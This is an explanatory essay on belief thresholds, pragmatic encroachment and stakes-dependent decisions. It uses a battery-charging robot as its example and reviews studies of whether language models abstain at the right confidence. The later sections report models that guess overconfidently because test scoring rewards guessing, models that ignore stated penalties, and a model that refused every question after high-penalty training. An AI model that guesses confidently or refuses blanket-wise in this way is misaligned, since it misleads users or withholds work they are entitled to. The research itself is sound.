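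An agent that believes whatever meets a threshold of credence can end up contradicting itself. Suppose a technician has 20 packs and tells the robot that exactly one is faulty, but not which. The robot's credence that any given pack is safe is 95%, so with a threshold of 95%, it believes each pack is safe. If it also believes whatever follows from its beliefs taken together, it believes that all 20 are safe, while believing that one is faulty. Henry Kyburg described this problem in 1961 using a lottery in which each ticket will almost certainly lose but one must win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises at 99.9% with one faulty pack among 1,000.

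Kyburg avoided the contradiction by denying that an agent may always combine its beliefs. The drawback is that people constantly rely on arguments with several premises. Still, his solution seems right for the robot, whose three 95% judgements about the cells, the charger and the sensor gave it only 85.7% confidence in a safe charge. Requiring 100% credence for belief would also remove the contradiction, but then the robot would believe almost nothing about its battery.

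Lotteries also suggest that a high credence isn't enough for knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, imagine someone who holds a one-dollar ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. A buyer offers one cent for it. The holder reasons that the ticket will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing, and that a cent is better than nothing. This reasoning is absurd, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average, even though the holder can be 99.99% confident that it will lose. Hawthorne and Stanley say the reasoning fails because the holder doesn't know the ticket will lose.

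If the robot is 95% confident only because 95% of packs in the batch are safe, its position resembles the ticket holder's, and perhaps neither robot knows that its pack is safe. A robot that had inspected its own pack would have a better claim to know.

### Pragmatic encroachment

If knowledge requires less than certainty, it is hard to say how much less, because any fixed level seems arbitrary. *Knowledge, certainty and practical factors* (Vollet 2017) calls this the threshold problem. Weatherson (2023), in *Knowledge*, argues that relying on a fixed level would also lead to bad decisions. A cook's evidence that a guest isn't allergic to peanuts might be just above the level, but the cook still shouldn't plan the meal on that assumption, since a mistake could kill the guest. Weatherson concludes that how much certainty knowledge requires depends on the question someone is trying to settle.

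Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical stakes help determine whether someone knows a claim or is justified in believing it. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended a version in 2002, and Jason Stanley defended another in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005).

Under the test in Fantl and McGrath's version, an agent that knows a claim should rank its options as it would if it took the claim for granted. A robot that takes it for granted that charging is safe should prefer charging, which is then worth 100, to holding back. The robot at the box has the same preference without that assumption, because charging is worth 70 to it at 95% confidence. It passes the test and may know that charging is safe. For the robot near the crowd, charging is worth −249,905 without that assumption, so it should hold back. It therefore fails the test and doesn't know that charging is safe.

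In a choice between charging and holding back, this test makes the break-even confidence the minimum for knowledge. The threshold is no longer arbitrary, but a larger reward can produce knowledge. If the gain from charging near the crowd rose to 500,000, the break-even confidence would fall to 90.9%, and the robot, with its 95% confidence, would pass the test without learning anything more about the battery. Vollet, who defends the traditional view that only considerations bearing on truth matter to knowledge, denies that encroachment solves the threshold problem satisfactorily.

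Weatherson thinks the important factor is long odds, not high stakes. He knows what he had for breakfast, but he wouldn't bet on it at a billion to one. If a charge in the metal box would gain only 1 and an explosion would still lose 500, little would be at stake, but the break-even confidence would be 99.8%, and a robot that was 95% confident shouldn't rely on the battery being safe. The formula supports Weatherson here because the break-even confidence depends on the ratio of the loss to the gain, not on their size.

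Encroachment doesn't remove the lottery problem either. Hawthorne and Stanley describe an action that may bring a £10 fine under each of two laws. The person considering it is 90% sure that each law is in force and 80% sure that both are. Suppose the action's benefit is worth £19.50. The expected fines are £18, so the action is worthwhile. It is still worthwhile if one law is taken for granted, which raises the expected fines to £18.89, but not if both are, which raises them to £20. By Fantl and McGrath's test, the person could know that each law is in force without knowing that both are.

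The traditional reply to encroachment is that stakes change only what an agent should do. Either both robots know that charging is safe or neither does, and the one near the crowd needs more confidence before acting. The break-even rule alone then explains the difference between the robots, and a robot doesn't lose knowledge by moving across a room. But, awkwardly, a robot might truthfully say, "I know charging is safe, but I mustn't charge, because the battery might explode," which sounds close to a contradiction.

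The traditional reply is enough for deciding whether the robot should charge. One can apply Fantl and McGrath's test for whether the robot knows only after working out whether charging is worthwhile, and that already settles the decision.

### What people say about knowledge

Part of the case for encroachment rests on how people use the word "know". In a well-known pair of stories, a couple see long queues at a bank on a Friday and consider coming back on Saturday. One of them remembers the bank was open on a recent Saturday. Stanley expects us to say that this person knows the bank will be open when little depends on the deposit, but not when a late deposit would be disastrous.

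A rival theory, contextualism, predicts the same pattern. It holds that the standard for correctly using the word "know" rises with the stakes for the speaker. On Stanley's view, the relevant stakes are those for the person whose knowledge is in question.

Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, tested the prediction on 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries. Each participant read one of two versions of the story. In the low-stakes version, the deposit wasn't urgent. In the high-stakes version, the bank would refuse an important cheque unless the money arrived before Monday. In both, a man named Bob says he knows the bank will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks earlier, and the bank will in fact be open.

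Rose and colleagues excluded the 22% of participants who misjudged how important the deposit was. Among the remaining 3,530, 85% of those who read the low-stakes version said Bob's statement was true, compared with 82% for the high-stakes version, a statistically significant but tiny difference. When asked whether Bob really knew or only thought he knew, 63% of the low-stakes group and 58% of the high-stakes group said he knew. Rewording the question therefore lowered the shares by more than 20 percentage points, while raising the stakes lowered them by 5 at most.

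Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, found a much larger effect using a method that Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou introduced in 2021. Participants imagined telling a colleague, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow," and then receiving a phone call. In the imagined call, they either discussed family matters, learned that it would be a disaster if their pay didn't reach the bank by Saturday, or heard evidence that the bank might no longer open on Saturdays. Participants then said whether they stood by their claim. In another set of stories, the colleague remembered the bank's hours, and participants had claimed that the colleague knew.

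In Shurakov's second experiment, people first chose whether to claim knowledge. The experiment excluded the 53 of 450 who declined, because they had no knowledge claim to take back. Each percentage below is based on 100 people.

| Subject of the phone call | Withdrew claim about themselves | Withdrew claim about the colleague | Withdrew claim in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family matters | 7% | 11% | 6% |
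| Higher stakes | 53% | 61% | 43% |
| Evidence of Saturday closing | 95% | 94% | 95% |

The results for the colleague are hard for Stanley's view to explain. The speaker's pay was at stake, not the colleague's, and on Stanley's view what the speaker stands to lose shouldn't affect what the colleague knows. Contextualism fits the results better, and Shurakov thinks they also seriously challenge the traditional view.

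The challenge to the traditional view is less clear, because standing by a claim is an action. The partner on the phone may rely on the claim, so a speaker who still thinks it is true has a reason to stop vouching for it when a mistake would be disastrous. Shurakov argues that Dinges and Zakkou's findings already count against explanations based on what speakers merely imply. But participants said whether they stood by the claim, not whether it had been true when they made it.

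The wording of the question matters in other studies too. In one by Ángel Pinillos, people said how many times a student would have to proofread a paper before he knew that it had no typos, and they gave higher numbers when more depended on the paper. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* tested 17 populations in 11 countries and found that stakes affected people's judgments about how much evidence someone would need to know something, but not their judgments about whether someone with given evidence knew it. People may answer the first question by thinking about how much checking would be sensible, which is a question about action.

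The large study is good evidence that stakes barely affect how people judge a stranger's claim to know, and Shurakov's is good evidence that stakes do affect which claims people will stand behind. A defender of the traditional view can accept both findings. But neither study involved a threat to anyone's life, so people might answer differently about a robot near a crowd.

### Acting on what one knows

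Hawthorne and Stanley argue that an agent should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if the agent knows it. When the best choice depends on whether the claim is true, knowing the claim is also enough to make it an appropriate reason.

They support the principle by pointing to how people criticise one another. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent, even if she was very confident and the needle turns out to be fine. We would say much the same about an owner who let the robot charge near the crowd and was lucky.

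Hawthorne and Stanley also think that Fantl and McGrath have the explanation backwards. They hold that charging near the crowd is irrational because the robot doesn't know that charging is safe. Under their principle, a correct action can still be criticized if it is done for a bad reason. In one of their examples, a surgeon performs an operation that is worth the risk, but does so on the grounds that the patient will not die. A robot at the box makes the same mistake if it reasons "the battery is safe, so I should charge". Charging is the right thing to do there, but the same reasoning would lead the robot to charge beside the crowd.

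Hawthorne and Stanley's principle still allows acting under uncertainty, because agents may act on probabilities they know. A driver who doesn't know which fork leads to a restaurant may turn left if she knows that left is more likely. Likewise, the robot at the box may charge if it knows that charging is likely enough to be safe. Understood this way, the principle is compatible with the break-even rule, provided the robot's 95% is well founded.

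*How to act on what you know* (Heil 2024) discusses Baron Reed's well-known counterexample to the claim that knowledge is enough for action. A researcher asks you when Julius Caesar was born. A correct answer earns a jelly bean, a wrong one brings an extremely painful electric shock, and silence brings neither. You know the answer is 100 BC, though you aren't absolutely certain. Should you answer?

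Heil values the jelly bean at 1 and the shock at −1,000, which puts the break-even confidence at 99.9%. But Hawthorne and Stanley give every known claim a probability of 1. The risk of a shock is then zero, so answering is worth 1 and you should answer, which hardly anyone would think sensible.

A supporter of encroachment can reply that the threat of a shock removes your knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley are sympathetic to this reply but admit that it doesn't help with low-stakes bets at extreme odds, such as risking three dollars to win a tiny fraction of a penny. They also suggest that answering could be the right choice and still reveal a dangerous disposition, since the same person would answer in similar cases where they only seemed to know. This suggestion explains why we would worry about the person, but it still implies that answering is right.

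Other defenders of the principle, including Timothy Williamson and Moritz Schulz, require especially secure knowledge, such as knowing that one knows, when the stakes are high. Heil prefers to say that stakes change how we rely on what we know, so we can rely on a known claim without treating it as certain.

The jelly bean case is a serious problem for any system that treats what it knows as certain before it calculates. A planner that assigns "charging is safe" a probability of 1 will value charging near the crowd at 100 instead of −249,905. Each of these repairs has to put the 5% chance that charging is unsafe back into the calculation to prevent this. The case is not a problem for the other half of the principle, that an agent should use only what it knows as a reason.

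Basing decisions only on knowledge can also justify acts that result from inattention. In *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, Fassio and Gao describe Grace, who is hunting for her keys and looks straight at them on the table without registering them. She doesn't know where they are, so under a theory that takes its probabilities from her knowledge, she should keep searching. Such a theory would also justify charging a swollen pack when the robot's software had ignored a clear camera image of the swelling. Fassio and Gao find verdicts like this wrong, though they acknowledge that philosophers' intuitions differ.

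### Elvis and the umbrella

Mueller and Ross argued in 2017 that people can act properly without knowledge. Rich (2021) describes their example in *The key to the knowledge norm of action is ambiguity*. Elvis is wearing his blue suede shoes and is deciding whether to buy an umbrella. Buying it costs him 20 whether or not it rains. Without it, he loses 50.01 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. The two options are equally good when the probability of rain is 20/50.01, or 39.992%.

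Elvis's credence in rain is 40%, which is exactly what his evidence supports. His expected loss without the umbrella is 0.4 × 50.01 = 20.004, which is 0.004 more than the umbrella costs, so he should buy it. But nobody can judge the chance of rain that finely. His evidence might easily have supported 39% while he still arrived at 40%, and he would have been wrong to think rain likely enough to justify the umbrella. A belief that could so easily have been false isn't knowledge. Mueller and Ross conclude that Elvis acts properly on a credence that doesn't amount to knowledge.

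Rich replies that the example depends on using expected utility with a precise credence. If Elvis has read on a reliable weather site that there is a 40% chance of rain, he may well know that probability, and then he acts on knowledge. If he has only glanced at the sky, he probably knows something vaguer, perhaps that the chance of rain is between 35% and 45%. Rich calls this an ambiguous state and says Elvis needs a decision rule designed for such states.

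Rich's rule weights the lowest and highest expected values of each option according to the agent's attitude to ambiguity. To keep the values positive, she adds 50.01 to every payoff. The umbrella is then worth 30.01 whatever the chance of rain, and going without is worth between 27.51 and 32.51. An agent that considers only the lower figure buys the umbrella. Weighting the two figures equally gives 30.006 for going without, which Rich rounds to a tie with the umbrella. An agent that gives the higher figure more weight goes without.

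Suppose the robot knows only that the chance of a safe charge is between 90% and 98%. At the box, charging is worth between 40 and 88, so the robot should charge. In the room it is worth between −1,910 and −302, and near people it is worse still, so the robot should hold back in both. The range leaves the choice unsettled only when it includes the break-even confidence. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,900, break-even is 95%, and charging is worth between −100 and +60. A robot that gives these two values equal weight gets −20 and holds back. It would charge if it gave the lower value less than 3/8 of the weight.

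Rich's reply shows that the example doesn't refute the knowledge principle, because its defenders can reject the decision theory that Mueller and Ross rely on. The reply won't persuade someone who thinks Elvis may simply use his best estimate of 40%. The original difficulty can also return at the edges of the range. If a decision depends on whether the lower limit is 35% or 35.1%, Elvis probably doesn't know that either. A range is still practical for the robot because it shows when a precise 95% would suggest more evidence than the robot has.

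### The same dispute in science

Rudner began a similar dispute about science by arguing that scientists must judge how serious a mistake would be before they accept a hypothesis. On his view, a laboratory could accept "this pack is safe to charge" for use in a metal box but refuse to accept it for use in a hospital ward, based on the same test results.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists' job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and that they needn't accept or reject them. Decision-makers can then combine these probabilities with their own gains and losses. He added that a scientist usually couldn't weigh how serious an error would be anyway, because the same hypothesis may guide many decisions with very different consequences. For example, a laboratory that tests a battery may not know where its customers will charge it.

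Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that having a credence doesn't require accepting a further claim about it. This seems right for a robot that only uses its credence, but it is less convincing for a published figure. Before a laboratory publishes "95%", someone has to choose a model and decide when to stop testing, and poor choices could harm customers.

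Isaac Levi took a middle position in 1960. He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting one as the answer to a question differs from acting on it for a practical purpose. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), he proposed that inquirers weigh the risk of error against the information they would gain, leaving out practical losses. On this view, both robots could use the same standard to accept that charging is safe, though only the one at the box should charge. The distinction offers little protection if an operator forgets it and treats "accepted" in a laboratory report as permission to charge.

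Heather Douglas renewed Rudner's argument in 2000 by pointing out that scientists risk error well before they accept a hypothesis. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous tissue on a slide was a tumour, and experts who examined the same slides reached different counts. Counting every doubtful case as a tumour risks needless regulation, while counting none risks leaving people exposed to a carcinogen. Douglas argued that scientists should consider such consequences when deciding how much evidence is enough. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she added that they must not treat the consequences as evidence, for example by believing a chemical is harmless because they want it to be.

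Her argument weakens Jeffrey's claim that scientists can leave all judgements about how bad an error would be to others. If a technician labels slightly bulging cells "normal" when compiling the records from which a robot calculates its 95%, that figure already depends on a judgement about which mistakes are tolerable. Jeffrey's advice can still help, because the technician could record the amount of bulging, or mark those cells as doubtful, and leave more of the judgement to people who know where the robot will charge.

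### What the battery monitor should report

A battery monitor that may serve several locations should report its confidence that the battery is safe as a number, such as 95%. A separate part of the robot, which has the charger's location, can then apply the right threshold. If the monitor reported only "safe", its designer would have to choose one threshold for every location, and no single threshold suits both the box and the crowd. The part that applies the threshold needs a separate test of whether it does so reliably.

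Numbers are also easier to combine. Suppose an owner's screen marks 20 packs "safe" without showing that the confidence in each is 95%. The owner may conclude that the whole fleet is safe, as in the lottery problem. But if the packs' faults are independent, the chance that all 20 are safe is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The owner could calculate this if the screen showed the confidence for each pack.

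The monitor has to report the number precisely enough for the decision. If it rounds to whole percentages, it will display both 99.6% and 99.998% as "100%". The first is enough for the room, but charging near people at that confidence has a value of −19,900. Reporting the chance of an explosion as "1 in 250" or "1 in 50,000" would avoid the confusion. When the evidence is thin, the monitor should also give a range. It should always state which claim the number refers to, so that nobody mistakes confidence in the cells for confidence in the whole charge.

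A plain word such as "safe" is still useful, because someone glancing at a panel may have no time for a calculation. If the charger is bolted inside a metal box, the possible gains and losses are always the same, so the designer can do the calculation beforehand. But the panel should display "safe to charge in this box", because the robot may later use a different charger.

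## Whether people and language models follow the threshold

A battery monitor's 95% confidence estimate can be correct and still not prevent an accident, because a person or program must compare it with the right threshold. Psychologists have long tested whether people's decisions match the thresholds implied by their own values. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on language models, which now plan actions for some robots.

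### Jurors and doctors

In a survey that C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982, US federal judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at about 90% on average. Other researchers have derived the threshold indirectly, by asking people how good or bad each of the four possible trial outcomes would be and applying the four-payoff formula to their answers. In the studies of this kind that Terry Connolly discussed in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals* (1987), the thresholds were mostly between about 50% and 60%.

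A short calculation shows why. Suppose someone gives a correct verdict of either kind a value of 1, convicting an innocent person a value of 0, and acquitting a guilty person a value of u. Convicting is then better by 1 − u if the defendant is guilty and worse by 1 if the defendant is innocent, so the break-even confidence is

1 / (1 + (1 − u)) = 1 / (2 − u).

If u is 0.2, the threshold is 55.6%. It reaches 90% only if u is 0.89, which means rating a wrongful acquittal almost as good as a correct verdict, and few people would do that.

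Either people want less certainty than they claim, or their ratings don't capture how much worse they think a wrongful conviction is. The second explanation is plausible because someone who strongly disapproves of both errors will rate both near the bottom of the scale. A robot's owner could be just as inconsistent, asking for 99% confidence while describing losses that require only 83.3%. A designer should therefore ask the owner about both the required confidence and the losses, and point out any conflict.

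People can respond to a threshold when they get it as a number. In *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors a civil case and one of three standards of proof, stated in legal wording for some jurors and as a percentage (51%, 71% or 91%) for others. Verdicts for the plaintiff became rarer as the percentage rose, but stricter legal wording did not have that effect.

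Doctors sometimes demand too much certainty before treating a patient. Paulin Basinga and colleagues studied clinicians in Rwanda who had to decide whether to treat suspected tuberculosis after a negative sputum test. Untreated tuberculosis often kills, and the drugs are much less dangerous, so treatment is worthwhile even at a low probability of disease. *Why Are Clinicians Reluctant to Treat Smear-Negative Tuberculosis?* (2007) found that clinicians wanted a considerably higher probability before they would treat.

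### When the outcome is frightening

To follow the threshold, people also have to pay attention to probability, which is harder when an outcome is frightening. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but not dangerous electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

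| Possible outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the probability rose, the payment to avoid losing money increased 18-fold, but the payment to avoid the shock increased by less than half. Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, meaning that people focus on the bad outcome and hardly consider how likely it is.

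Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Roland Wolkewitz compared people's choices with their own valuations in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (2014). Participants first said how much they would pay to avoid side effects of medicines. They then chose between medicines with different risks of those side effects, and between gambles that replaced each side effect with the amount they had named. Many chose differently in the two tasks, although the amounts and probabilities matched. They also attended less to the probabilities when choosing between medicines.

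These studies used hypothetical outcomes. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, failed to reproduce another experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, in which people chose between money and a kiss from a film star. The shock result still illustrates how an owner could err in either direction. Near people, charging at 99.9999% confidence is worth about 95, but an owner who can think only of the explosion will forbid it. An owner who isn't picturing an explosion may permit charging at 95% confidence.

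### A scoring rule that states the threshold

Language models have a different incentive to ignore the threshold. Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise its score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* mentions a chatbot that gave three different wrong dates when asked for the researcher Adam Kalai's birthday. On such a test, even a random date would score better on average than "I don't know", because it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

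Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed test instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With that gain and loss, the break-even formula gives a threshold of t, much as it gave Chow's rule for character readers. At a threshold of 95%, the penalty is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so guessing a birthday at random would score about −18.9 on average. In the robot case, the equivalent penalties are 5 for the metal box, 200 for the room, and 50,000 for charging near people.

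The rule can also reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns t. Multiplying the original scores by 1 − t and adding t gives these values, so a model that maximizes its expected score should make the same choices under either version. Kalai and three co-authors tried this approach on four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the models abstained more as t rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained would have.

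### Raising the penalty

Wang and colleagues, who applied the break-even formula to language models in their measure of regret, built a test called RiskEval to see whether models become more cautious as the penalty for errors rises. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, so the break-even confidence ranged from 9% to 99%. The prompt gave the penalty, but the model had to work out the threshold.

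The models tested were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Next-Thinking, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its reasoning mode. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects; GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. On all three tests, the models' abstention rate barely changed as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

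The models' stated confidence also stayed almost the same, as it should have. Their decisions should have changed, but on Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer as an abstention if the model's stated confidence was below the break-even figure. To make results at different penalties comparable, they divided each score by 1 plus the penalty. On this scale, a model that answered everything wrongly would score −0.91 at a penalty of 10 and −0.99 at a penalty of 100. Applying the threshold this way raised the ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam by between 0.313 and 0.685. GPT-5-nano improved the most, from −0.688 to −0.004.

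Even so, all ten models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The threshold could not correct their overconfidence. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their uncertainty but fail to act on it. On these very hard questions, several of the models also estimated it badly. On GPQA Diamond, where most models were much better calibrated, nine of the ten had positive average scores across all penalties, and the outside threshold raised every model's score, but by less than on the very hard questions.

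### Naming the option to abstain

A model that abstains more after reading a rule about confidence may only be responding to the suggestion that it can abstain. To separate this effect from that of the threshold, Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). In the main comparison, each checkpoint answered 500 short factual questions with various thresholds in the prompt. Some prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

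| Threshold in the prompt | Average abstention without the added line | Average abstention with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold.

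The checkpoints already abstained on 93% of questions, so they had little room to become more cautious. This doesn't fully explain the result, because four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions also moved by at most 3.4 points. A model could follow the rule and abstain almost everywhere if it gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being correct, but it would be badly underconfident. Moon's outside filter, with a threshold of 50%, let through 46% of the checkpoints' answers, and 71% of those were correct.

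A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 90% unless its confidence has changed. Without the added line, the checkpoints made inconsistent decisions like this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%.

Moon also gave the checkpoints the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. Responsiveness to the threshold would be 1 for a model that followed the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignored the threshold. The checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold hardly changed how often either abstained.

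A robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its owner adds "you may decline to charge" to its instructions, and the robot starts declining to charge in the room. The owner might conclude that the robot now understands the danger, but it may be just as likely to decline in the metal box.

### Evidence that confidence does drive abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B do use their confidence, although the results above might suggest otherwise. The models first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, adjusted to fit its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

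GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor the researchers examined. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. A fixed threshold at that level would be right if an error were about 3.3 times as bad as a correct answer was good.

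To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed Gemma's confidence directly. They compared its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. They then added or subtracted the difference while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without this change, 66.5% when they pushed it towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

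This is good evidence that something closely tied to confidence controls abstention, but weaker evidence that confidence alone does. The researchers chose the high-confidence and low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added may have included part of the decision to abstain.

In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given percentage. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they followed the instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at an instructed threshold of 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%. With four options, a random guess has a 25% chance of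 being correct, so a model following that instruction should never have abstained.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. The original prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when allowed to. Their results therefore apply to models and prompts that readily produce abstention, and a model with an ordinary prompt may respond much less to the threshold.

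### How the findings fit together

To follow the threshold, a model has to recognize which of its answers are doubtful and change how much doubt it accepts when the stakes change. Kumaran and colleagues mainly showed that models can recognize doubtful answers. RiskEval and Moon's experiments found that models were poor at adjusting to the stakes. A model can therefore abstain on the questions it is least sure of and still abstain equally often whether an error loses 1 point or 100.

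The instructions may explain why the threshold had more effect on GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to estimate its confidence silently, compare that with a stated percentage, and choose option 5 if its confidence was too low. The models in RiskEval had to derive the percentage from a penalty. Moon's prompts did state a percentage, but the models were smaller and had to write their own answers. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

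Under the formula that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's decisions, a robot that followed the threshold as loosely as GPT-4o did would often make the wrong choice about the battery. Leaving out question difficulty, which had little effect, a robot with 95% confidence would abstain about 58% of the time at the metal box's threshold of 83.3%, and about 70% of the time at the 99.998% needed near people. It would therefore refuse more than half of the worthwhile charges in the box and still plug in the battery near people about three times in ten. These figures are only an illustration because the formula comes from quiz answers, but they show that a model can respond to a threshold and still be unsafe.

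### Training models to heed the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. Mohamadi, Wang and Li blame the way developers train models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so it learns to always attempt an answer.

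Their remedy, called reinforced hesitation, includes the penalty in the training reward. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with different values of λ. The copy trained with no penalty answered 11.4% of problems wrong and almost never abstained. The copy trained with λ = 10 answered 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%. If each error loses 10 points, the average score per problem is about −0.25 for the first copy and +0.35 for the second.

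A robot may need different thresholds in different places, so a single model that adapts to a stated penalty would be more useful than separately trained copies. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty and including it in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty increased, compared with a 34-point difference between the separately trained copies over the same range of penalties.

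High penalties can also make a model stop answering. In experiments on logic puzzles, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, abstained on everything after training with λ = 20, which corresponds to a threshold of 95.2%, close to the robot's 95%. A low penalty has the opposite problem. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the common rewards of +1, 0 and −1 set the threshold at 50% whatever the stakes are.

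*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes one reason a model may fail to learn from a changing penalty. The paper's training method generates several responses to a question and rewards each by comparing it with the others. If every response attempts an answer, raising the threshold lowers all the scores equally, so the comparisons don't change. The model can learn from the higher threshold only if at least one response is an abstention.

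Training can also produce caution that disappears when the prompt's wording changes. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, which it had not seen in training, it answered 1% of questions. When the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. Training on four thresholds made the model answer less often as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence still removed most of its caution. An owner who asked such a robot for shorter messages might unknowingly make it less cautious about charging.

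### Putting the threshold outside the model

A separate program can compare confidence with the threshold every time, as CATWAY does when it uses a table of losses to decide whether a robot should act. Changing the prompt can't change such a program's threshold, but the program still depends on the confidence figure it receives.

Terven and colleagues improved that figure by training a separate scorer to judge answers from Qwen3-14B. At thresholds of 65% and 85%, a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence let through 20% of the model's trivia answers, and 23% of those were wrong. With the new scorer, 31% got through and 14.5% of those were wrong. Attempts to train the answering model itself were inconclusive.

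The improvement only partly carried over to questions from another source. The new scorer still did better on average than the original filter there, but worse than never answering. Moon found a similar problem with a filter calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another. At a threshold of 75%, that filter also scored worse than never answering.

### From quiz questions to physical actions

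Newer or larger models may do better, but the evidence is limited. The most recent commercial model in RiskEval was Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025, and Moon tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when it was given the probability. OLMo 2 32B also scored better at a threshold of 75% than it would have by always abstaining, which none of the 12 smaller checkpoints did. But it did not abstain more as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%; its abstention rate fell slightly, from 40% to 37%.

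All these experiments also use questions with known answers, and declining to answer a question is very different from declining a physical action. After abstaining, a model can move on to the next question, but a robot that declines to charge still has a low battery and must find another option. The penalty in a quiz is given in points, whereas a robot may have to notice that people are nearby and judge how much harm an explosion would do. The largest penalty in RiskEval was 100, while the ratio of loss to gain is 200 in the room and 50,000 near people. A model might be more careful when lives are at stake, or it might treat "charge the battery" as a routine instruction and never consider abstaining.

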